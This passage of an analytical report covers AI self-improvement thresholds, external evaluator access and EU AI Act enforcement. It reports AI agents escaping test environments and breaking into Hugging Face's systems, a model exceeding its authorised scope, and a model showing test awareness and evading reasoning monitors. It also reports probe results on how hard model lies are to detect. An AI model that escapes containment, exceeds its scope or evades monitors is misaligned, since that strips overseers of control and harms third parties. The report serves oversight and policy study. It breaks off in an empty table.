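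The 1.88 figure is Anthropic's own, but METR published a nearly identical estimate within days of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The newest, which METR calls Model 4, finished training between September and October. Mythos 5.2 is a version of the earlier Model 3.

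Anthropic nevertheless concluded in the card that its internal use of Mythos 5.2 did not double its rate of progress. The interval for R extends to 2.28, but R measures acceleration from every cause, while the card's conclusion is only about AI's contribution. METR thinks that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. With METR's estimate of 1.9 for R, AI alone would account for a rate of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or roughly 1.7 times, which is below the threshold.

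That calculation is also shaky. METR considers the 80% very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers presumably already had some help from AI during the baseline period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025, so a comparison with research done entirely without AI would give a higher number. But 1.9 could be too high, because the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check and METR warns that growth in the baseline period may have been unusually low.

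Surveys don't resolve the question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Still, the answers cast doubt on the calculation from April, because progress had roughly doubled with a boost far below 40 times. If employees exaggerated, the boost was even smaller.

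METR's staff were less inclined than Anthropic to leave the matter open. Ajeya Cotra, who works there but described the project as her colleagues', wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. METR also compared the August Risk Report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development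 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

### Two answers in two days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a filing with the US securities regulator. In the 2 November version, it warned that it might be approaching the threshold. In the 10 November version, dated the day after it released Mythos 5.2, it treated the threshold as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Anthropic explained that it had reached this decision because of its general pace of progress and the abilities it expects later models to have, not because of anything it had observed in current ones.

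The card and the filing don't strictly contradict each other, since Anthropic could believe both that Mythos 5.2 had not doubled its pace and that a later model would. But the card covers only what the current model has done and omits the "expects" half of the policy's test, so anyone who read only the card would have reached the wrong answer. Mowshowitz goes further and argues that Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 itself as having reached the threshold. FutureSearch, which forecasts whether Anthropic will formally announce that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds, does not count the filing alone as such an announcement.

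It is also unclear how much the determination changed. McCandlish had already promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic was considering policy changes that would keep humans in control of frontier development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. The founders also told investors that safe development might require slower progress. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to check whether its safety measures were keeping up and to pause if they were not. Since February 2026, the policy has allowed it to continue after reaching the threshold and publishing its reasoning.

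### Three decisions about Astra

OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra was less ambiguous. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities. Reaching OpenAI's highest threshold therefore restricted the release but did not prevent it.

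Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This finding concerned the model's propensity. Restricting accounts can keep hacking tools away from criminals, but it does much less to stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest customer.

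In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach that level. OpenAI tested whether the models could diagnose failed research experiments, write faster code for its own chips, speed up the training of a small language model, and improve an existing model within a fixed budget. thezvi notes that the two models score very close together on OpenAI's general capability index but clearly differ on several other tests. A regulator who used a general index to set obligations would probably have treated them alike.

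OpenAI also said that a model at this level could alter evaluation results or put flaws into research software, which could weaken the safety measures on later models. The company responded with more monitoring for misaligned behaviour and stronger containment during training and testing. In its own tests, however, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some settings, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI was therefore relying more heavily on monitoring while some of the evidence that monitoring works had become weaker. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for making the designation but doubts that the safeguards would be sufficient when they mattered most.

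OpenAI said a current model had reached a self-improvement threshold in the same month that Anthropic said its current model had not. According to Mowshowitz, Epoch's index places the two companies' latest models almost level. But the thresholds differ. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines High self-improvement as roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is a much lower bar than doubling a whole company's progress. Comparing whether two companies' models have reached their thresholds is therefore not a useful way to compare how dangerous the models are.

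### Can judgement be bound in advance?

Mowshowitz complains that companies gather a lot of data, see that the new model is somewhat better than the last, and only then decide whether that crosses a threshold. He describes Anthropic's risk assessments as "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. If a company hasn't written down beforehand which results would cross the threshold, it can find a reason to decide that the threshold hasn't been crossed when it is under pressure to launch.

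One reply is that no formula could make these decisions, because benchmarks are imperfect proxies and a fixed cut-off means little once models saturate the test. If Anthropic had tied its research threshold to the tasks it used in 2025, every new model might now exceed it regardless of the pace of research. Experts have to consider all the evidence, including experience of using the model, which no benchmark captures.

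This is a good argument against automatic cut-offs, but not against deciding how to handle uncertainty before the results arrive. The figures for Mythos 5.2 give different verdicts under different rules:

| Rule | Result for Mythos 5.2 | Threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate must be at least 2 | 1.88 | No |
| The threshold counts as reached unless the 95% interval excludes 2 | 1.62 to 2.28 | Yes |
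| At least a quarter of repeated fits must reach 2 | 32 of 100 | Yes |
| The company must observe or expect a doubling | Anthropic expects one | Yes |

None of these rules requires a better test, and Anthropic could have chosen any of them before it saw the data. The second would probably be the most sensible for a severe risk, because a company that can't measure its own acceleration precisely would have to act as though it were high, which would also give it a reason to improve its measurements. But noisy tests would trigger costly safeguards for models that don't need them, and a company could respond by making its intervals look narrower than they are.

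A fixed rule could also tempt a company to adjust the model instead of changing its verdict. Anthropic gave METR an early version of Mythos 5.2 to test, and Mowshowitz quotes a passage that describes this version as stronger at AI research than the released model. He considers it plausible that the company weakened the model to stay below two. He offers no direct evidence, and ordinary changes late in training could explain the difference. Weakening a model before release would be a good safeguard for customers, but it would do nothing about the stronger version that the company's own researchers might still be using.

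## How much access do outside evaluators get, and how much do they need?

METR could dispute Anthropic's account of its research pace because it had worked inside the company for eleven weeks. Most outside evaluators get far less access. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently they often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access, and people have argued since about what that promise covers.

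### The case against black-box audits, and the reply

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A black-box tester can find individual failures, but has trouble working out what causes them or how many similar ones exist. Gradients make the search for failures more efficient because they show which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. Further training can recover knowledge that a model's refusals conceal. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) makes a similar case about deception, but accepts that black-box tests are valuable for preliminary assessment.

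Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which should include operating records. An auditor could have studied a model's weights for months without discovering that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were not running on contractor chats.

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur viewed black-box access more favourably later in 2024, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They called it the minimum that any auditor should get. It is efficient and exposes fewer trade secrets and less private data than deeper access. It also makes audits easier to standardise, because an auditor can send the same questions to every company's model whatever its design. When a test needs only an ordinary account, other people can repeat it, and the developer has little say over what the tester publishes.

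The two papers are compatible, since a minimum level of access can be necessary without being enough. It is harder to decide how much more access an auditor needs for a particular claim.

### Model, information and time

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that separates three aspects of access: model access, which ranges from black-box to white-box; model information, which includes training data and safety documentation; and the evaluation time frame. They combine the first two into three levels, from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information).

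Time is worth considering separately because a short deadline can keep evaluators from making full use of generous access. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6. In that time, a team can run tests it has already built, but it would struggle to train new probes, check them and follow up on the results.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues grade audits rather than access, using four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The upper levels address the possibility that a developer might give auditors misleading evidence, which most voluntary testing does not address.

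An audit can also cover a whole company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, but the companies approved which non-public information could appear in it. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of model releases.

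### Three simulated audits

A regulator can't tell from these schemes how much an extra level of access is worth. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure this. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to audit the model using whatever information about it was available.

They varied how many of the model's layers the probe could see (access), how many queries or transcripts it had (data), and how many adjustable values it contained (compute). They ran every combination 64 times, with different random choices. By connecting the combinations that performed equally well, they could look for the rate at which one resource substitutes for another, such as how many extra queries make up for a layer that the developer won't reveal.

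In the first audit, the probe estimated a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Extra access rarely helped. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

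The second audit tried to detect a dishonest developer, such as a lender that is asked about one applicant and sends back its model's answer for another. In the experiment, which used 1,500 small classifiers, the substitute was always a similar case that the model decided the other way with about the same confidence. A yes or no alone is consistent with either case, so a probe that saw only these predictions did no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.50), regardless of its size or how many queries it made.

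Detection improved as the probe saw more of the model. Adding the middle layer barely helped, but then adding the layer nearest the input raised the AUROC by as much as 0.05, probably because that layer retains details of the applicant that later layers discard. The average gains add up to an AUROC of only about 0.69, so even with full access the probe missed many substitutions on average. The dishonest developer in this experiment passed on genuine activations from the wrong case. Goyal and colleagues expect that inventing convincing activations for many layers would be difficult, but they did not test this.

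The third audit used probes to look for lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models were told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe's input included each question and reply but not the instruction.

| Audit | More access | More data | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (reduction in average error) | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.10 with probes of at least 10,000 parameters | 0.02 to 0.10 |
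| Manipulation (gain in AUROC) | 0.08 from the raw score behind the prediction, 0.06 from the last hidden layer, almost nothing from the middle one, 0.05 from the first | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
| Lies (gain in AUROC) | 0.13 on average from the hidden layer nearest the output, 0.01 or less from each deeper one | About 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

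In the lie-detection audit, more data only partly made up for less access. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 scored by a probe with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. With both the 3,000 transcripts and the hidden layer, the score was 0.98.

The value of access also varied between models. Probes given only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access added much more for Mistral. A law that based its access requirement on results from Gemma might give auditors of Mistral too little access.

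All these scores are for the kind of lie the probes had trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. When a model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than guessing. More transcripts generally made the probes slightly worse at detecting new lies, and more access had the same effect for some lies. This is probably because the extra information lets the probe learn quirks of its training examples. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe may partly learn to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which a model with its own reasons for lying would not have received. Cooney and colleagues had similar trouble with lies that models learned in training.

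The experiment supports basing access on the claim being audited, but its numbers are a poor guide to how much access evaluators of frontier models need. Two of the audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third used open models and benchmark transcripts. The maps of equal performance show the best of the 64 runs, selected using the test data, which a real auditor couldn't do. "Compute" means the size of the probe, which had at most 30,000 parameters in the lie-detection audit. The small gain from compute therefore doesn't show whether evaluators need millions of tokens per attempt to draw out a dangerous ability. The access scale also leaves out weights, further training, training data and staff. Much of the disagreement between evaluators and OpenAI is about access to training records and staff.

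### What evaluators got in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, giving them six days in total. They could not query the main model involved in the attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More time would probably have helped them more than access to more of the model's internal activations.

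The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a closer arrangement that METR and Redwood Research tried at OpenAI that summer. Each sent one researcher, who worked with OpenAI's internal code and documents. They found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

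On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Passages from the agreements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* show that the terms differ considerably.

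Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them or their successors under control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can examine transcripts, monitoring records and intermediate versions of the model. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on agreement about its scope.

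Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve the models, though it will also publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned that down. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but a company that helps fix a model isn't well placed to certify it afterwards.

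Anthropic has announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm. The most informative comparison with OpenAI's agreements, though, is METR's stay at Anthropic. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) supplies some of Apollo's terms in this table:

| Arrangement | Time | Access | People | Redaction and publication | Reported by |
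|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face review at OpenAI | Six days | Seven questions agreed beforehand; no queries to the main model | Three researchers, on site by invitation | Public report; OpenAI could redact any non-public information | Goyal and colleagues; Mother Jones |
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code and documents | Two researchers, accompanied on site; access to some technical staff | Broad public summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions | The Straits Times |
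| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Code, training data, training records and intermediate models, for agreed models, periods and questions | Six evaluators, who may speak to employees OpenAI has authorised | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Infobae; thezvi |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI approves each embedded evaluator | Transluce controls its report; OpenAI may request redactions; nothing public about internal-only models | Transluce |
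| METR at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | Internal benchmark scores and data on training | About 15 staff interviews | Public report; Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | METR |

Evaluators' publication rights at OpenAI improved between the summer and November. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from their summary. Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affected their conclusions, so readers will at least know when evidence is missing.

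The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is more serious. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. It also argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish anything about it.

### How employee-like is the access?

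None of the four agreements gives evaluators the access an ordinary employee has. Transluce says this about its own agreement. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. She values these conversations because employees can point out what evaluators are missing.

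Apollo also faces limits on publishing what employees say. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule helps keep unverified remarks from being published as findings. However, an evaluator may need the logs to verify a remark independently, and OpenAI also controls access to those.

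OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. This response is harder to accept because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more than a pilot. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, recalls evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman's pledge. He asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all and says nobody had a good answer.

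Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that the disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was interpreting the evaluation's whole scope as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Chen, evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and Apollo can ask for more. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right about the contract.

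They can judge whether the scope Meinke describes would be enough. Apollo has to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims about training and internal use cover many models and a lot of activity. Apollo might refute them with one clear counterexample from a small sample, but confirming them requires much broader evidence. If one training run in ten rewarded subversion, an evaluator who saw one run at random would have a 10% chance of seeing one that did.

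OpenAI's largest training run is a sensible place to start, since a problem there would matter more than one in a small experiment. But finding no problem in part of one run could not support a claim about OpenAI's training in general. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

### Trade secrets, security and independence

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary users can sometimes extract training data from a model or use its answers to train an imitation. An evaluator who has seen training code and unreleased results knows things that would be valuable to a competitor, and Reuters has reported that companies worry about this. Weights are even more sensitive, because anyone who stole them could train away the model's refusals. Secrecy can also serve safety if the withheld details could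 help other companies speed up, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argued about METR's report.

The case for independence is that OpenAI influences nearly everything that determines what evaluators find. It agrees the questions with them, decides on requests for more access, authorises the employees and can request redactions. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that the company can also set different terms for each assessor. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason not to press too hard, even if it is unpaid. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides its devices and workspace.

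Some protections for secrets control what information leaves the company and hinder evaluators very little. METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and "de facto white-box" access keeps evaluators from copying the weights. OpenAI's published protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which presumably make it harder to take knowledge straight to a rival. Hiding internal messages or choosing which employees may speak also protects secrets, but it limits what evaluators can learn, so a company should have to give a specific reason for it.

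Publication also involves compromises. The public may not see all of Transluce's findings, but the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive them in full, without redactions. Transluce can also take disagreements over access or redactions to the committee. This is much better than leaving the full report with the managers whose work it examines, although the committee is still part of the organisation under review.

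Transluce also plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. Reporting conditions in a common form would let readers compare an evaluation at OpenAI with one at Anthropic. If evaluators refused to work below a shared minimum, companies could not choose the evaluator that accepted the weakest terms.

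Goyal and colleagues suggest negotiating over all the resources together. For example, a developer that won't reveal activations could offer more queries. The auditor should probably accept that offer for a fairness audit but should refuse it for detecting manipulation, since no number of yes-or-no predictions raised the probe's performance above chance. They also describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many more outside auditors who see less but are more independent. A regulator could use both, because outsiders can repeat black-box tests on a released model while embedded evaluators check training and internal records.

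Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. According to thezvi, none of the four agreements addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce and OpenAI intend to come closer to that question in a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include examining how test results influence decisions to release a model.

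## What can the European Union demand and enforce?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to make developers of general-purpose models hand over documents and open their models for testing, and to fine them if they refuse. It doesn't need the developer's agreement, whereas evaluators inside OpenAI see only what OpenAI has agreed to show them. So far the Commission has only asked questions. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, carries out most of this work.

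### Which models the rules cover

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to have such capabilities. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel, so a company can't be sure of avoiding the rules by training more efficiently.

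Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure from attack. These systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

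The Act sets no pass mark for safety tests. A developer doesn't break the law just because its model gets a bad result, but it has to reduce the risk and be able to show how.

These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this matters little for the frontier because the leading models are all newer.

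### What the Code of Practice asks of a test

"State of the art" is too vague for a company to plan around, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and addresses many of the weaknesses that make test results hard to interpret.

The chapter calls for evaluations that measure what they are meant to measure, produce findings that carry over to real use, and give the same result when repeated. Elicitation should at least match what the relevant attackers could manage, and testers should reduce the chance that the model is sandbagging. Evaluation teams should get adequate time, computing power and access to the model, including its activations and gradients where appropriate. A developer that used only an ordinary account to test a model trained to refuse harmful requests would have trouble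 showing that this complied with the Code.

Developers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process, or they looked early, for example with a public call, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the developer must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

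The second exception could cover many cases. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as small. A developer could shrink it further by offering terms that good evaluators reject, so the AI Office would have to examine those terms to judge whether the developer had made a serious effort to find an evaluator.

The developer puts the results in a Model Report and sends it to the AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. Deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Christoph complains that regulators elsewhere can't easily reuse reports that lack a common structure. He wants each report to state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had and how they elicited the model's abilities.

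Signing the Code is voluntary. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories and explains that signing neither replaces the law nor exempts anyone from it. A signatory gets a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that hasn't signed must show by other adequate means that it complies. But a signature doesn't settle whether a particular test was good enough. Following the Code also doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, as following formal European standards would.

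### How far into a model the Commission can look

The Commission's powers start with Article 91, which lets it ask for the documentation that developers must keep, or for anything else it needs to assess compliance, according to SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). The Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation first.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which ordinary software customers send questions to a model,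 so the wording covers both black-box access and much deeper access, though it doesn't mention weights or activations.

The procedural rules do mention weights. The Commission published a draft in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to the law firm CMS (2026). It adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

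Article 2 of that regulation lists access to "model weights" and to the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". This access may be as broad as that of the developer's own employees. The regulation therefore covers access to a model's internals. It doesn't name activations, but anyone who can run the model's weights can record its activations, and permission to modify the system state seems to cover steering.

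The access has to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so the Commission would need a reason to demand weights when outputs could answer the question. A developer could also argue in court that the parent law names only source code and that a procedural regulation can't extend the power to weights. The Commission could make a good reply by citing the words "further appropriate technical means", but no court has ruled on the point. The regulation also doesn't specify what kind of finding about a model's internals would prove anything.

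The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would record what the Commission's testers do. This is a sensible precaution, because a developer that could read the test questions could train the next version of its model on them. But companies also use such logs to notice when someone is copying their model weights, which is harder to detect with the logs off. The regulation allows the Commission to have them disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

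Outside experts can do the testing on the Commission's behalf. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with model developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have agreements with OpenAI. These agreements don't automatically bar them, but independence may be hardest to establish for the people who know frontier models best.

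### Four or five meetings about Mythos

The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, in the spring before these powers applied, the Commission held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access to it. Anthropic had given the model to selected technology and security companies, and Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government tester that had examined it directly. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative.

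It isn't clear whether Anthropic refused the Commission access to its Mythos model, because Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, avoided saying whether the Commission had formally asked for it. He also had no specifics on how the Commission would keep such access secure. Anthropic did decline a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier as promising that the Commission would get access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began in August. Anthropic later offered ENISA access, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

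Britain's institute had no power to compel Anthropic either, but it had years of experience testing models and a working relationship with the company. In the spring, these were more useful than a law that nobody could yet enforce.

### The first requests, and the questions about incidents

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that companies had already received them.

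The word "simple" in the requests' title, "Simple request for information", could mislead a recipient. According to Mondaq, companies need not answer a simple request about an AI *system*, such as a finished product, but a developer that ignores a request about a general-purpose *model* risks a fine.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One set covered the security of models, independent external evaluation, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. News reports often apply the figure of 30 to the safety questions too, so it doesn't reliably show how many frontier developers had to explain their tests. The Commission hasn't named the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said it had skipped some developers because it was already in close contact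 with them, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

OpenAI and Anthropic then faced questions about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reports that both companies had informed EU officials of the incidents. They had also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Among other general questions, the Commission asked frontier developers whether they run models in environments that the models can't break out of.

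ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November Virkkunen asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had happened and which models had caused them. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but these didn't give an overall picture, and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If that is right, the Commission can't rely on a reporting duty alone to learn about incidents.

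The Commission has two other sources of information. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for employees and contractors of model developers, and another for companies that build products on somebody else's model. There is also a general complaints tool, but it doesn't accept complaints about model developers' duties.

In early December, the Commission had no formal proceedings open. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans to open proceedings against both companies in December, or possibly January.

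### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies would have a serious defence. The Act doesn't apply to "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*). Some lawyers say this exemption covers the summer's incidents because the agents were taking part in tests.

The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a system outside the laboratory. Neither company meant to run one, which weakens the argument that the exemption doesn't apply because Hugging Face's servers were real. A second argument, which Bloomberg attributes to its sources, is that the incidents show poor risk assessment during internal research. According to Arab 48, Virkkunen also says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

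The second reply seems better, at least for models that the company later sold or was already selling. Article 55 requires developers to assess the risks of these models, and an assessment that overlooked a known escape would be hard to defend. The exemption covers only work done before release, so it gives a company little protection when it runs new tests on a model it has already released. The exemption is strongest for a model that the company never releases, which leaves a gap, because such a model can still do harm from inside the company's test environment.

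### From a doubtful report to a fine

Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its Model Report says that the model can't seriously help a beginner make a known pathogen, because none of 520 harmful prompts produced usable instructions. The testers had left the model's refusals switched on, and the developer says it could find no outside evaluator. The AI Office has good reason to doubt the claim, since the test says more about the refusals than about what the model can do. This is how the case could proceed:

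| Power | What happens | What the Commission needs |
|---|---|---|
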